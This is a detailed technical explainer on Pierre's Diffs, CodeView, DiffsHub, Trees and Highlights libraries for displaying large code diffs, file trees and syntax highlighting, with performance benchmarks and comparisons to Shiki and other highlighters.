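By default, the pool has one fewer worker than the computer has logical processors, but at least one and at most three. A diagram in the same documentation still shows the default as eight. If a worker fails at startup, the pool tries one replacement. If all the workers fail, the main thread does the colouring, and the page works but may stutter.

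Diffs can also save coloured code, by default for up to 100 files and 100 diffs, so it doesn't have to colour the code again when the reader scrolls back. The app has to give each version of a file its own key. If the app changes the code but reuses the old key, Diffs returns the old result, which could be a serious mistake in a review.

For a file with tens of thousands of lines, sending data to and from the workers can also take up most of the main thread's time, even though the workers are meant to free that thread. amadeus suggests that a server could send the colours in pieces instead.

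### Using less memory

When a program cuts a line out of a long text, a JavaScript engine may store a reference to the line's place in the original instead of copying the characters. This is usually efficient, but a single 40-character line can keep a patch of hundreds of megabytes in memory. Diffs now copies the lines it needs, so the browser can discard the original patch.

CodeView also reuses the containers that display files, emptying each one and filling it with the next file. Each container has a shadow DOM with style rules, theme colours and icons. CodeView used to create and discard containers during fast scrolling, which left the browser with a lot of memory to clean up and could cause pauses.

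Each file used to have its own copy of settings such as line wrapping, so changing one setting meant updating tens of thousands of copies. The files now share a single set.

In CodeView, every file or diff has a version number, which the app must increase when it changes anything, such as a comment. CodeView can then detect changes by comparing two numbers instead of two large records. It also keeps unfinished edits and the undo history when the edited rows leave the page.

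### What Pierre measured

The published figures come from amadeus's article and the Syntax interview. Neither source names the browser or the machine for any of them.

| Test | Size | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the diff between Linux 6 and 7, before and after copying lines | Over 700 MB | 2.4 GB, then about 1.15 GB | amadeus |
| Time to parse that diff after the same work | Over 700 MB | About 80% less | amadeus |
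| Memory saved by sharing settings | Over 700 MB | 20–30 MB | amadeus |
| Colouring a TypeScript file with Shiki | 2,000 lines | A few milliseconds | amadeus |
| Parsing a file full of merge conflicts, before and after an AI rewrote the parser | 20,000 lines | 20 ms, then about 0.5 ms | Syntax |
| Wait before GitHub starts sending the Linux diff | About 150 MB | 12–15 seconds | Syntax |

An AI agent found the first two improvements in about an hour by trying changes to the parser and checking each against existing tests. Sharing settings saved about 2% of the remaining memory, a saving amadeus describes as anecdotal. The main benefit was probably that settings change faster, but there is no figure for this.

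The size of the Linux diff is also uncertain. DeMarzi told Syntax that it was about 150 MB and 8 million lines, but the figure in the article, published two days later, is more than 700 MB. Pierre's claim of 36 million lines would fit the larger file, since both pairs of figures give about 19 bytes per line. DeMarzi may have been thinking of a different comparison or an incomplete download.

These tests mostly measure memory and parsing. They don't include frame rates or the time until the first line appears, and none compares CodeView with GitHub's page on the same pull request. The memory figures suggest a big difference, because GitHub's page could use over 1 GB on changes with thousands of files, while CodeView used about 1 GB on all of Linux. But GitHub's figure covers only JavaScript memory and Pierre doesn't say what its figure covers, so the two may not be comparable.

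### DiffsHub

DiffsHub is a public website that opens changes from GitHub in CodeView. Readers can open a pull request there by replacing `github` with `diffshub` in its address. Pierre announced the site on 20 May 2026, and DeMarzi called it a marketing piece for CodeView. The site has displayed a change that rewrote Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust, and an even larger update to Node.js.

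The site can show only what GitHub sends it, and users can't log in to GitHub through it, so it can't show private repositories. The browser extension better-diff gets around this by combining the same libraries with a GitHub login.

DiffsHub also has a file list, which it makes with Trees. BaseHub's *How are diffs and trees libraries integrated in diffshub?* explains the connection with code from Pierre's repository. OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 wrote the answer from one particular commit, so details may have changed since. According to this answer, neither library depends on the other, and DiffsHub's own code joins them as follows:

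1. Diffs parses the patch into one record per file.
2. DiffsHub turns each record into an item for CodeView and a path for Trees, and stores which path belongs to which item.
3. When the reader clicks a file in the list, DiffsHub looks up its item, opens it if it is collapsed, and scrolls CodeView to it.

DiffsHub also marks files in the list as added, deleted or renamed. It parses each file as it arrives, without waiting for the whole patch, and adds it to the next batch for both displays. Trees inserts the new paths without rebuilding the list. Pierre's documentation supports the CodeView part of this account. It describes the same functions for adding, updating and scrolling to items, and recommends adding items directly when a list is very large or still arriving.

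### Is a 500,000-line diff worth showing?

nerdypepper's objection on Hacker News was that nobody reads a diff of that size. Walker, in a note also titled *On Rendering Diffs*, admired the work but wondered "who has this problem". If it takes two minutes to scroll through a diff at top speed, Walker asked, is a diff going to help?

amadeus partly agreed in the thread and called rendering 500,000 lines "a meme". But a reviewer may need one specific change in a branch that a team has worked on for months, or the few files that matter in a change full of test snapshots, which are saved outputs that tests compare with new ones. Agents make this more common, since they may produce the tests and sample data along with the program. The Bun rewrite is an extreme case. Jarred Sumner described it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) as a port of about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising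 Anthropic's Claude. Nobody could read all of that carefully in 11 days, but a reviewer who suspects a bug in one part still has to be able to open it.

This is a good reason to support large diffs, and it applies to much smaller changes too. A 25,000-line change already exceeds GitHub's documented limit, and the file a reviewer needs could be in the part GitHub leaves out. Showing the whole change lets the reviewer check that file, but the file list and the new search panel are probably more useful than fast scrolling for finding it.

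amadeus told another commenter that syntax-tree diffs, which nerdypepper wanted instead, were one of Pierre's next big projects. They would still leave a lot to show when an agent has written thousands of lines of new code.

### Known failures

Safari causes the most trouble. Very fast scrolling can still expose blank areas there, despite the sticky technique. Safari 26 also has a bug that can make the page jump as the mouse moves if an app combines its own button beside the lines with the default hunk separators. Pierre advises developers to use the built-in button or a different separator.

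Very long lines were a problem in every browser when amadeus wrote the article. CodeView leaves out rows above and below the window but not text to the left and right of it, so a minified JavaScript file with all its code on one line could still fill the DOM. Diffs now shows only the start of any line over 1,000 characters, without colours, and adds a button to show the rest. During aggressive scrolling, the browser's own layout and painting can take up most of the remaining work. Pierre has used AI agents to try to reduce it, without much progress.

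Phones are also a weak point. In the thread that amadeus started, akdor1154 complained that scrolling on mobile felt bad. amadeus said this was not Pierre's experience and asked for details. akdor1154 was using Firefox for Android on a Nokia XR21 to view a pull request linked from DiffsHub's home page, and said small movements felt worse than large ones because the text didn't stay under the finger. A million-line demo of CodeMirror, an older open-source code editor, had worked fine for akdor1154 apart from some half-drawn areas during fast scrolling. amadeus replied that CodeView doesn't interfere with the browser's scrolling, and guessed that loading so much data into memory might be slowing the whole phone down.

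## Trees: how a list of paths becomes a file browser

DiffsHub uses the Trees library to show the file list beside its diffs, and OpenAI uses it for file browsing in the Codex app. An app gives Trees a list of paths, each a line of text giving a file's name and the folders that contain it. Trees turns the list into a sidebar of nested rows.

DepScope's *@pierre/trees* says the package first appeared on npm on 16 March 2026 and dates version 1.0.0-beta.3 to 22 April. Sexton called Trees almost a month old in May, probably counting from the 1.0 betas rather than the earlier previews. Pierre's documentation labels Trees a beta and warns of small changes between releases.

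The change from the previews was bigger. In the preview documentation of March 2026, Pierre Computer Company listed four ways to load the package, including one that added a custom HTML element to the page. The newer guides start with three options: plain JavaScript, React and the server. They also use a `paths` setting instead of `initialFiles`, so code from an early tutorial may no longer run.

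### From three paths to five rows

Pierre's documentation uses a project with three files:

```
README.md
src/index.ts
src/components/Button.tsx
```

`README.md` has no slash, so it belongs at the top level. `src/index.ts` implies a folder, `src`, with a file in it. The last path also starts with `src`, so `Button.tsx` goes into a new folder, `components`, inside the existing one. The app never has to list the folders separately. With everything open, the sidebar has five rows:

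```
README.md
src
  index.ts
  components
    Button.tsx
```

An empty folder doesn't appear in a list of file paths. Git doesn't record empty folders either, so this rarely matters for a repository.

The rows above follow the order of the list. Trees can keep that order if a server has already sorted the list. Otherwise it applies its default order or a sorting rule from the developer. For example, a team might want `file10` to come after `file9`, but strict alphabetical order would put `file10` before `file9`.

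The number of visible rows depends on which folders are open:

| Open folders | Visible rows |
|---|---|
| None | `README.md`, `src` |
| `src` | `README.md`, `src`, `index.ts`, `components` |
| `src` and `src/components` | All five |

An app can start with all folders open, all closed, or open down to a certain depth. It can also specify particular folders to open.

### A path as a file's identity

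Trees identifies every file and folder by its full path. Row numbers would be unreliable because they change whenever someone opens a folder further up, and file names would be ambiguous because a large project can have hundreds of files named `index.ts`.

Selection and focus both use paths. The selected rows are those a person has chosen, perhaps to delete them together. The focused row is the one the next key press affects. It is often selected too, but someone can select three files and then move the focus to a fourth. An app that reads the selection when it needs the focus could therefore rename the wrong file.

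The drawback is that a file's identity changes when the file moves. Suppose an app remembers which files are open in tabs, and someone renames `src` to `lib`. The path `src/components/Button.tsx` becomes `lib/components/Button.tsx`. Trees reports the folder's old and new paths and that it is a folder. The app must then update the stored path of every open file in the folder.

### The model behind the rows

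Trees keeps the open folders, the selection and the focus in a JavaScript object that Pierre calls the model. An internal engine, path-store, holds the paths. The rows on the page only display what is in the model. Like CodeView, Trees keeps only the rows near the visible area in the DOM, so a selected file further down may have no row. An app should therefore read the selection from the model instead of looking for highlighted rows.

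The model also separates the complete set of paths from the visible rows. If a coding agent creates `src/components/Card.tsx` while the `src` folder is closed, the set gains a path but the sidebar looks the same. Trees signals to the app which of the two has changed.

An app updates the tree with the functions `add`, `remove` and `move`, or combines several updates with `batch`. It calls `resetPaths` to replace the whole list.

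`useFileTree` creates the model once and ignores later changes to its settings. React developers can easily miss this because a React component normally updates when it receives new data. If the app passes in a longer list after an agent has added files, the sidebar still shows the old list until the app calls `resetPaths`.

### Preparing large projects in advance

Three paths take no noticeable time to process. In a project with 50,000 files, each four folders deep, the paths contain 250,000 file and folder names. Sorting n items takes roughly n × log₂ n comparisons, or about 780,000 for 50,000 paths. If the browser does this work, the page may freeze while it loads, and every visitor's computer repeats the work on every visit.

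A server can do it once for each version of the project and send everyone the result. Pierre provides two functions for this:

| What the app passes to Trees | Who builds the folders | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| `paths` | The browser | The browser sorts the list |
| The result of `prepareFileTreeInput` | The server | Preparation includes a sorting step |
| The result of `preparePresortedFileTreeInput` | The server | None, because the list is already in order |

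The last option is the fastest, but it only makes sense if the server already has the paths in their final order. Any mistake in that order would presumably appear in the sidebar, because Trees doesn't sort the list again.

Preparing the list of paths doesn't shorten it, so the browser still has to download it all. At 50 characters each, 50,000 paths come to about 2.5 MB before compression. The browser must still work out which rows are visible when someone opens a folder or searches.

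Pierre recommends raw paths only for demos, tests and very small trees that don't change. Its guide to large trees gives no timings and no number of files at which preparation starts to matter, so developers have to compare the two methods on their own projects.

Drawing the rows is simpler than in CodeView. Every row in a tree has the same height, so Trees can calculate exactly which ones belong in the window instead of estimating and correcting. The developer needs to give the sidebar a fixed height in CSS. Rows come in compact, default and relaxed sizes, and the `overscan` setting adds extra rows outside the visible area to make scrolling smoother.

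### Drawing the list on a server

The package is about 73 KB after compression, according to DepScope, and a browser has to download and run it before it can draw the list. To avoid a blank sidebar in the meantime, a server can draw the first rows:

1. The server prepares the paths and passes them to `preloadFileTree`, along with settings such as which folders are open.
2. It puts the resulting HTML in the page, so the visitor sees the file list before the JavaScript has loaded.
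3. In the browser, the app creates a model with the same paths and settings.
4. Trees connects the model to the existing rows, and the folders respond to clicks.

The server can't measure the visitor's window, so the developer estimates how many rows to draw. A sidebar 320 pixels tall needs 11 rows of 30 pixels each. Once the page has loaded, Trees uses the real height.

As with Diffs, the server and the browser must start from the same inputs. If the server draws `src` open and the browser's model has it closed, the visitor may see the wrong rows at first or the connection may fail. Pierre also tells developers to pass the result of `preloadFileTree` along unchanged and not to rely on its internal fields, which leaves Pierre free to change them.

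### Chains of folders

Some projects have folders that contain nothing but another folder. The path `docs/guides/setup/install.md` would normally take up four rows, and a reader would have to open three folders to reach one file. Pierre Computer Company's *Trees*, a product page for an early preview, demonstrates an option that collapses such a chain into one row:

```
docs/guides/setup
  install.md
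```

The option's name, `flattenEmptyDirectories`, is a little misleading, because none of these folders is empty.

Suppose someone adds `docs/guides/faq.md`. The `guides` folder now contains both a file and a folder, so the chain has to stop there:

```
docs/guides
  setup
    install.md
  faq.md
```

If the new file were `docs/guides/setup/update.md` instead, the three folders would stay on one row because `docs` and `guides` would still have one child each. `setup` can hold any number of files because it is the last folder in the chain.

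A flattened row represents several folders, so an app that lets people rename folders or drop files on them should check which path Trees reports for that row. If a row combines `docs` and `setup`, someone who tries to rename `docs` may not expect the new name to apply to `setup`.

### Marks for changed files

Reviewers often want to see only the files that changed. The app can give Trees a list of them:

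```
gitStatus: [
  { path: 'src/components/Button.tsx', status: 'modified' }
]
```

Trees marks `Button.tsx` as modified and adds a change mark to `components` and `src`. `README.md` and `index.ts` stay unmarked. If `src` is closed, its mark is the only sign in the sidebar that something inside has changed. The reviewer can't tell from the mark how many files changed or whether the changes matter.

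The early preview could mark files as added, modified or deleted, and the newer documentation adds renamed, ignored and untracked. Ignored files are those the project's settings exclude from Git, and untracked files are those Git hasn't started recording. An untracked file can easily be new work by a coding agent.

Trees doesn't run Git or watch the files on disk, so when an agent edits another file, the marks are out of date until the app calls `setGitStatus` with a new list. Deleted files no longer appear in an ordinary listing of the project's folders, so the app probably has to add their paths back for reviewers to see them.

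Developers can add their own labels with a function called `renderRowDecoration`. In Pierre's example, files whose names end in `.generated.ts` get the label "GEN", which could help a reviewer skip automatically generated code. Pierre asks developers not to use the Git marks for such labels. Trees can also take its colours, including those of the Git marks, from the kind of theme Shiki uses, so the sidebar can match the code next to it.

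### Searching by path

Trees has three search modes. They differ mainly in what happens to the parts of the project that don't match. Suppose the example project also has an open folder, `docs`, and someone searches for "button". All three modes show `Button.tsx` and the two folders above it:

| Mode | What happens to `docs` |
|---|---|
| `hide-non-matches` | It disappears |
| `collapse-non-matches` | It closes |
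| `expand-matches` | It stays visible |

Pierre recommends the first mode for most apps because people who search usually want a particular file. The others suit apps where the surrounding files help people understand the match. An app can use the search box that comes with Trees or connect its own, and can offer buttons that jump to the next or previous match.

The search covers paths only. Trees never receives file contents, so someone who remembers a function but not its file needs a separate search tool.

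A selected file's path stays in the selection when a search hides its row. In an app with a "delete selected" button, someone could then accidentally delete files they can't see. Pierre's sample code displays the number of selected items above the tree, which would at least give a warning.

### Renaming and moving real files

Someone who drags a file to another folder in the sidebar has so far changed only the model. Trees has no access to the real files, so the app has to do the rest:

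| Action | What Trees does | What the app has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open a file | Reports the selected path | Load the contents and display them, for example with Diffs |
| Rename a file | Lets the user type a name, then reports the old and new paths | Rename the real file |
| Drag a file | Moves the row and reports the new folder | Move the real file |
| Delete a file | Removes the path when the app calls `remove` | Offer the command and delete the real file |

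If a user drags `src/index.ts` onto the `components` folder, Trees first calls `canDrag`, which lets the app block certain files from being moved. Pierre's example protects `package.json`, the file that lists a JavaScript project's dependencies. A second check, `canDrop`, lets the app reject the destination. If both checks pass, Trees moves the row and calls `onDropComplete`, and the app can then move the file on disk or on its server.

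That last step can fail, perhaps because the user doesn't have permission to change the folder. The sidebar would then show the file in the wrong place. The app has to detect the failure and either call `move` to put the row back or load a fresh list of paths.

A successful move can also break the program. If `index.ts` loads the button from `./components/Button`, that address is wrong once `index.ts` is inside `components`. A full code editor may offer to correct such addresses. Trees handles only paths, so an app needs another tool to offer this feature.

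Pierre's example of the `canDrop` check blocks drops into `dist/`, a common folder for automatically built files, with a slash at the end of the path. Elsewhere the documentation omits the slash from folder names, as in `src`. A developer who follows that style and checks for `dist` would probably leave the folder unprotected.

### Keyboards and screen readers

The keyboard moves the focus through the visible rows, skipping files in closed folders and files that a search has hidden. Renaming starts from the focused row, so people can do it without a mouse.

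It is less clear whether users can move files with the keyboard. In another preview from March 2026, Pierre Computer Company listed support for keyboard drag and drop and said that folders would open when a user held a file over them. The newer guide to renaming and dragging mentions keyboard commands but not keyboard drag and drop. It advises developers to make the main actions available without a mouse, so a "Move to" menu command would be a sensible addition.

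When someone closes such a menu without choosing anything, the focus should return to the row they came from, but when they choose "Rename", it should go to the text box. Pierre's sample code therefore closes the menu with `restoreFocus: false` before it starts the renaming.

Screen readers, which read a page aloud to people who can't see it, rely on the elements in the page, but a virtualized list leaves most of its rows out. A program can compensate by using ARIA, the web's accessibility standard, to label each row with its depth and position, such as "3 of 40". Pierre's guides cover keyboard use in more detail than screen readers and don't explain how Trees labels its rows, so a developer would have to test this with a screen reader.

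Developers are responsible for making icons and short labels accessible. "GEN" means little when a screen reader reads it aloud, and Pierre recommends accessible text or a tooltip for any label that affects people's decisions. Its example gives the label the title "Generated file".

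## Highlights: colouring code as it is typed or generated

Trees shows which files changed, while a highlighter colours the code itself, either Shiki or Pierre's faster replacement, Highlights. OpenAI (2026) described Highlights in its purchase announcement as a recent release that keeps up as a developer types or an agent streams code, but did not name it among the libraries in the Codex app.

Both highlighters give each token a type and look up that type's colour in a theme, but they find the tokens differently.

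### Shiki's search patterns

Shiki runs TextMate grammars, named after the Mac text editor that introduced the format. A grammar is a set of rules for one language. Most rules pair a label, such as `constant.numeric`, with a regular expression, which is a search pattern such as "some digits, perhaps a dot, then more digits". The engine works through the code one line at a time. It tries the patterns that apply at its current position, takes the earliest match, labels it and continues from where the match ends.

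Other rules have separate patterns for a beginning and an end. In JavaScript, `/*` begins a comment and `*/` ends it. *shiki 0.0.3*, a docs.rs page about a highlighter for the Rust language, describes how such an engine carries open rules over to the next line, so a comment can run for many lines. The feature list of Nuri, a similar program for Go, also includes patterns that refer back to earlier text, and grammars inside other grammars, as when a web page contains JavaScript.

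This involves a lot of searching, because a grammar for a language like TypeScript, which is JavaScript with added type labels, has hundreds of patterns, and many can fail before one matches.

In return, developers get to use grammars that other people have written, for free. Microsoft's code editor VS Code uses the same kind of grammars, and according to Shiki's guide, developers' highlighting will evolve along with VS Code's languages. The web developer Dave Rupert chose TextMate grammars for the same reason. Rupert (2026) explains in *Introducing Microlighter* that a blog that mixes HTML, CSS, JavaScript and Ruby needed more patterns than one person could comfortably write.

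### One line through a lexer

Highlights has a lexer for each language instead. A lexer is a program that reads code from left to right and usually decides from the next character or two what kind of token is starting. Take this line of TypeScript:

```
const rate: number = 0.25; // tax
```

A typical lexer would find eight tokens, though Highlights may classify some of them differently:

| Token | What the lexer finds | Type |
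|---|---|---|
| `const` | A letter, so it reads to the end of the word, which is on its list of keywords | Keyword |
| `rate` | A word that isn't on the list | Variable |
| `:` | A colon in a declaration, so a type should follow | Punctuation |
| `number` | A word in the place of a type | Type |
| `=` | An equals sign with a space after it, so not `==` or `=>` | Operator |
| `0.25` | A digit, so it reads on through the dot and the other digits | Number |
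| `;` | A semicolon | Punctuation |
| `// tax` | Two slashes, so the rest of the line is a comment | Comment |

The lexer has to keep track of some of what it has read. The word `number` is a type here, but in `const number = 5` it would be a variable. Slashes are harder because a single slash can mean division or start a regular expression. In JavaScript, `/"/` is a regular expression that matches a quotation mark. A lexer that read the first slash as division would treat the quotation mark as the start of a string, and would probably colour the rest of the line wrongly.

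The lexer's state is the information it keeps as it moves through the code. At the end of the line above, the state is "ordinary code". If the line had ended in `/* tax`, the state would be "inside a comment", and the lexer would start the next line in that state.

### WebAssembly by hand

Pierre wrote the lexers in WebAssembly Text, the human-readable form of WebAssembly. Compilers generate most WebAssembly from languages such as Rust or C. Writing it by hand gives control over every instruction, but even comparing two words takes several steps.

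Highlights also needs SIMD instructions, which process several values at once. WebAssembly's SIMD instructions handle 16 bytes at a time, so a lexer looking for the end of a long comment could check 16 characters in one step.

WebAssembly isn't always faster than JavaScript. *Rust WASM vs TypeScript Performance* (Ganglani, 2026) describes a parser, written in Rust and compiled to WebAssembly, that ran 25% faster after a developer rewrote it in TypeScript. The WebAssembly version lost time because every value had to pass between it and JavaScript. Highlights avoids most of these crossings when an app requests HTML, because it returns the whole result as one block of bytes.

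The block of bytes can share memory with the highlighter, so the next call may overwrite it. If an app colours one file, keeps the bytes and then colours a second file, it could show the second file's code under the first file's name. Pierre tells developers who call Highlights directly to decode or copy the bytes before the next call.

### What a keystroke can change

Most edits affect the colours of one line. Changing 41 to 42 in `const answer = 41;` leaves every other line alone. But a reviewer who opens a comment can change the colour of everything below it. Here is a slightly longer version of the tax program:

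```
const price = 20;
const rate = 0.25;
const total = price * (1 + rate);
/* show the result */
console.log(total);
```

The reviewer types `/*` at the start of line 2. The part of Highlights that handles edits, `LiveTokenizer`, has saved the lexer's state for the document. It starts at the edited line and compares the new states with the saved ones:

| Line | Saved state at the end | New state at the end | What happens |
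|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code | Code | The lexer skips it |
| 2 | Code | Comment | The states differ, so the lexer continues |
| 3 | Code | Comment | The states differ, so the lexer continues |
| 4 | Code | Code | The states match, so the lexer stops |
| 5 | Code | Code | The lexer skips it |

Line 4 was already a comment, and its `*/` now closes the comment the reviewer opened. The lexer would produce the same tokens as before from there on, so it doesn't need to read past line 4.

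Without line 4, the comment would run to the end of the file. In a 10,000-line file, typing the two characters that open the comment would change the colour of 9,999 lines, and closing it would change most of them back.

An unmatched backtick can be worse. JavaScript uses backticks to both open and close strings that span several lines, so an unmatched one near the top of a file turns later strings into code and the code between them into strings. The next string doesn't correct this, as the next comment would for an unclosed comment, and the new states may not match the saved ones until the end of the file.

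To keep typing smooth in such cases, an app can tell `LiveTokenizer` which lines are visible. It then works in this order:

1. It processes any affected lines above the window, because they determine the state at the top of the window.
2. It colours the visible lines.
3. It colours the rest in the background, a slice at a time.

Until the last step finishes, lines further down may keep their old colours, and new lines may have only the default text colour. An app that needs the whole document, perhaps to export it, can call `flush()` to finish the work at once.

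`LiveTokenizer` also reports which parts of a line are strings, comments or regular expressions. An editor needs this to match brackets. In `console.log(")")`, the first closing bracket is part of a string, so an editor that counted it would highlight the wrong pair.

Editors that use TextMate grammars can also save the state of each line, as the list of rules still open at its end, and stop early in the same way. Highlights' advantage should therefore be greatest when an edit changes thousands of lines.

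### While an agent is writing

Code from an AI model arrives in small pieces. The simplest way to colour it is to start again from the top whenever a piece arrives, but the work adds up quickly. If 10,000 characters arrive in 100 equal pieces, the highlighter has to read:

```
100 + 200 + 300 + ... + 10,000 = 505,000 characters
```

That is about 50 times the length of the code. The `StreamTokenizer` in Highlights saves the lexer's state between pieces and reads each piece once, so it would read only 10,000 characters.

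The tokenizer returns colours one complete line at a time. In Pierre's example, the first piece of code is `const answer =`, and the tokenizer returns nothing because the line isn't finished. The second piece contains ` 42;`, a line break and `console.log(answer);`. The tokenizer then returns the first line and holds back the second until another line break arrives or the app signals the end.

Waiting for the whole line prevents some mistakes. One piece can end with a slash and the next can begin with an asterisk, which open a comment only when read together. A piece can also end halfway through a character such as "é", which takes up two bytes in the usual encoding. But an app that waits has to show the unfinished line without colours or find another way to colour it.

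Streaming is otherwise easier than editing, because new lines don't change the colours of the lines above. If an agent opens a comment, the lexer treats each new line as part of it until the agent closes it.

### Speed and memory

In October 2026 Pierre published two sets of speed tests and a memory test, all on an Apple M4 Pro. In the first set, from 5 October, Highlights and Shiki 4.4.1 turned large files into HTML. Pierre's *Highlights* gives the median speeds relative to Shiki:

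| Language | File size | Speed compared with Shiki |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 517 KiB | 298 times faster |
| CSS | 379 KiB | 244 times faster |
| HTML | 474 KiB | 220 times faster |
| JSON with comments | 292 KiB | 157 times faster |

For the TypeScript file, Pierre also measured peak memory in five fresh processes. The median was 50 MiB for Highlights, 155 MiB for Shiki with its JavaScript engine and 349 MiB for Shiki with its WebAssembly engine. These figures include the program that runs the JavaScript, so they probably understate the relative difference between the highlighters. If that program used 40 MiB, for example, Highlights would account for 10 MiB and Shiki with its JavaScript engine for 115 MiB.

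The other speed test, from 21 October, used version 0.2.0 of Highlights in the Chromium 153 browser. Its input was ten copies of `three.min.js`, a compressed 3D graphics library, totalling 5.56 million characters. Pierre took the median of three runs, each after a warm-up.

Shu Ding of Vercel Labs had already tested most of the same programs on the same input. Ding, in *27.5KB language-agnostic WebGPU syntax highlighter*, reports one run from 8 September, also on an M4 Pro but in Chrome 152. The last column converts Pierre's times into speeds:

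| Highlighter | Pierre's test | Ding's test | Characters per second in Pierre's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 0.08 s | Not included | 69.5 million |
| gpu-lexer | 0.40 s | 0.47 s | 13.9 million |
| Sugar High | 0.76 s | 0.86 s | 7.3 million |
| Prism.js | 0.99 s | 1.20 s | 5.6 million |
| Highlight.js | 1.35 s | 1.32 s | 4.1 million |
| Starry Night | 10.5 s | 11.1 s | 530,000 |
| Shiki | 28.3 s | 30.4 s | 196,000 |

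Highlights was about 350 times as fast as Shiki. At these speeds, Highlights could colour about 1.2 million characters in the 17 milliseconds a browser has for one frame, while Shiki could colour 3,300, or roughly 80 lines of code.

Ding's results are close to Pierre's for every program that both tested, so Pierre doesn't seem to have handicapped Shiki. But the 0.08 seconds for Highlights comes from Pierre's own test, and nobody outside the company has published a comparable time.

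WebAssembly probably explains only part of the gap. Sugar High is plain JavaScript and was 37 times faster than Shiki, while Highlights was about 10 times faster than Sugar High. The two slowest programs, Shiki and Starry Night, both run TextMate grammars.

The programs didn't all do the same work. Highlights and Shiki returned tokens with colours, gpu-lexer returned only the type and position of each stretch of code, and most of the others returned finished HTML. The comparison between Highlights and Shiki is fairer in this respect than the other comparisons in the table.

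The test input, ten copies of a compressed library, is also unlike the code people normally review, and the result is hard to reconcile with Pierre's earlier statements about Shiki. In May, amadeus wrote that Shiki coloured a 2,000-line TypeScript file in a few milliseconds. At 40 characters a line, such a file has 80,000 characters and would take 0.4 seconds at the October rate, perhaps a hundred times longer. Compressed code may be unusually slow for Shiki, or the two figures may cover different parts of the work. The first set of October tests suggests that Highlights is much faster on other large files too, but it gives only ratios, not times.

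The difference in speed may not matter for short pieces of code. TanStack, an open-source project, timed its own small highlighter against Shiki on 334 code samples from its documentation. TanStack's highlighter took 4.6 milliseconds and Shiki took 182, about 40 times as long. But Shiki still needed only about half a millisecond per sample, which no reader would notice.

Even with a faster highlighter, the browser still has to draw the same page. A test of Pierre's Words library, which can use Highlights for its code blocks, gives some idea of the effect of faster highlighting. Pierre streamed a 5.4 KiB AI code review into a web page with highlighting turned on. Words took 11.6 milliseconds to process all the updates, and a rival called Streamdown took 70.2, about six times as long. Part of that difference must come from how the two libraries process the text around the code.

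Some developers instead reduce how much the browser has to draw. Microlighter, Rupert's highlighter, uses a newer browser feature that colours ranges of text without wrapping each token in its own element. This would avoid creating the 110,000 elements for a 10,000-line file, but the feature doesn't allow bold or italic text.

Pierre ran all its tests on an M4 Pro, a fast laptop chip. Both highlighters would be slower on a cheap phone, but the faster one would help more there, because a delay too short to notice on the M4 Pro could cause a visible stutter.

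### How accurate the colours are

Pierre notes that its browser test measures only speed, not the quality of the highlighting. A program could win by colouring everything the same. Highlights does much more than that, but Pierre hasn't published how often it gets a token wrong, and the outside comparisons of Ding and TanStack don't cover accuracy either.

Highlights returns tokens in a format compatible with Shiki's, but Pierre warns that the boundaries between tokens and their types can differ. Most such differences are harmless, such as colouring `number` as a type instead of a keyword. A mistake about where a string or comment ends is more serious because the wrong state carries over to the following lines. A reviewer could then take working code for a comment and skip it.

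TanStack calls its own speed comparison with Shiki "not equivalent work", because Shiki's grammars are much more accurate. Highlights could also be trading accuracy for speed, though a lexer with 16-byte instructions may well be both fast and thorough. Developers can check by running Highlights and Shiki on their own code and comparing the colour of each character.

gpu-lexer, Ding's experiment, shows how such a comparison might look. It has no grammars or language-specific lexers. It splits code into words, spaces and symbols, and a tiny AI model with 41,321 parameters then guesses a type for each piece from the code around it. The model runs through WebGPU, which lets a web page use the computer's graphics chip. It has only nine types to choose from, such as comment, string and keyword, and it can guess even in a language it has never seen.

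Ding measured how often the model agreed with Shiki on files that it hadn't seen in training. The labels differed in 12.57% of cases, or one in eight. Agreement was above 95% for JavaScript and Python but below 50% for Visual Basic. For a wider comparison, Ding used 1,069 files in 25 popular languages and gave more weight to languages with more programmers:

| Highlighter | Agreement with Shiki |
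|---|---|
| gpu-lexer | 90.2% |
| Prism.js | 87.0% |
| Starry Night | 85.1% |
| Highlight.js | 84.7% |
| Sugar High | 76.3% |

A program can disagree with Shiki and still be right. Starry Night, which also runs TextMate grammars, differs from Shiki in 15% of cases, some of them presumably because the two use different names for the same thing. Languages that a program doesn't support count as zero, which lowers Sugar High's score in particular. A score for Highlights on these files would still help developers judge it, especially if someone checked the disagreements by hand.

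### Choosing a highlighter in Diffs

Developers choose with a setting called `preferredHighlighter`, which has three possible values:

| Value | How it finds tokens | Needs WebAssembly | Accepts custom TextMate grammars |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shiki-js`, the default | Search patterns in JavaScript | No | Yes |
| `shiki-wasm` | Search patterns in WebAssembly | Yes | Yes |
| `highlights` | Lexers in WebAssembly | Yes, with SIMD | No |

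Some browsers lack WebAssembly or SIMD, and some websites block WebAssembly through their security rules. Pierre therefore recommends calling `canUseWASM()` first and falling back to `shiki-js` if it returns `false`. With this fallback, two people looking at the same diff may see slightly different colours.

Only one highlighter can be active on a page, and the first part of the page to start one determines which. Suppose a help panel shows a small code sample with the default highlighter, Shiki, and a large diff on the same page is set to use Highlights. If the help panel loads first, the diff will also use Shiki. The app can check which highlighter is running with `getHighlighterType()`, but it has to shut down every component using that highlighter before it can switch. The same limit applies within each worker thread and each server thread.

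CodeView uses workers to colour code, but Pierre says that Highlights usually performs best without them. This makes sense if the main thread can colour a file faster than it can send the code to a worker and get the result back.

A company with its own programming language may already have a TextMate grammar for it, because VS Code needs one. Shiki can use that grammar, but to add the language to Highlights, developers have to write a lexer in WebAssembly Text, which few people know. Highlights also requires custom colour themes to be in the format of Zed, another code editor, though the built-in theme names work with all three settings.

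Highlights is adding languages quickly. The product page listed 84 in October, Pierre counted 152 in its tests of 16 November, and the documentation listed 190 by the end of that month. Ding counted 242 grammars for Shiki. The October speed tests therefore used a much smaller version of Highlights, and 0.2.0 is unlikely to be the latest release. New lexers don't necessarily slow down the old ones, but they make the download bigger unless an app loads only the languages it needs.

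Pierre doesn't say explicitly why Shiki is still the default. Highlights is in beta and its functions may change, which would be reason enough. Switching everyone over would also break apps that rely on custom grammars and sites that block WebAssembly, and it would change colours that people are used to. Maintenance may matter more in the long run. When TypeScript gains new syntax, Shiki can take an updated grammar from the people who maintain it for VS Code, while Pierre has to update its own TypeScript lexer, one of 190 it now has.

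## Codex and the other products that use the libraries

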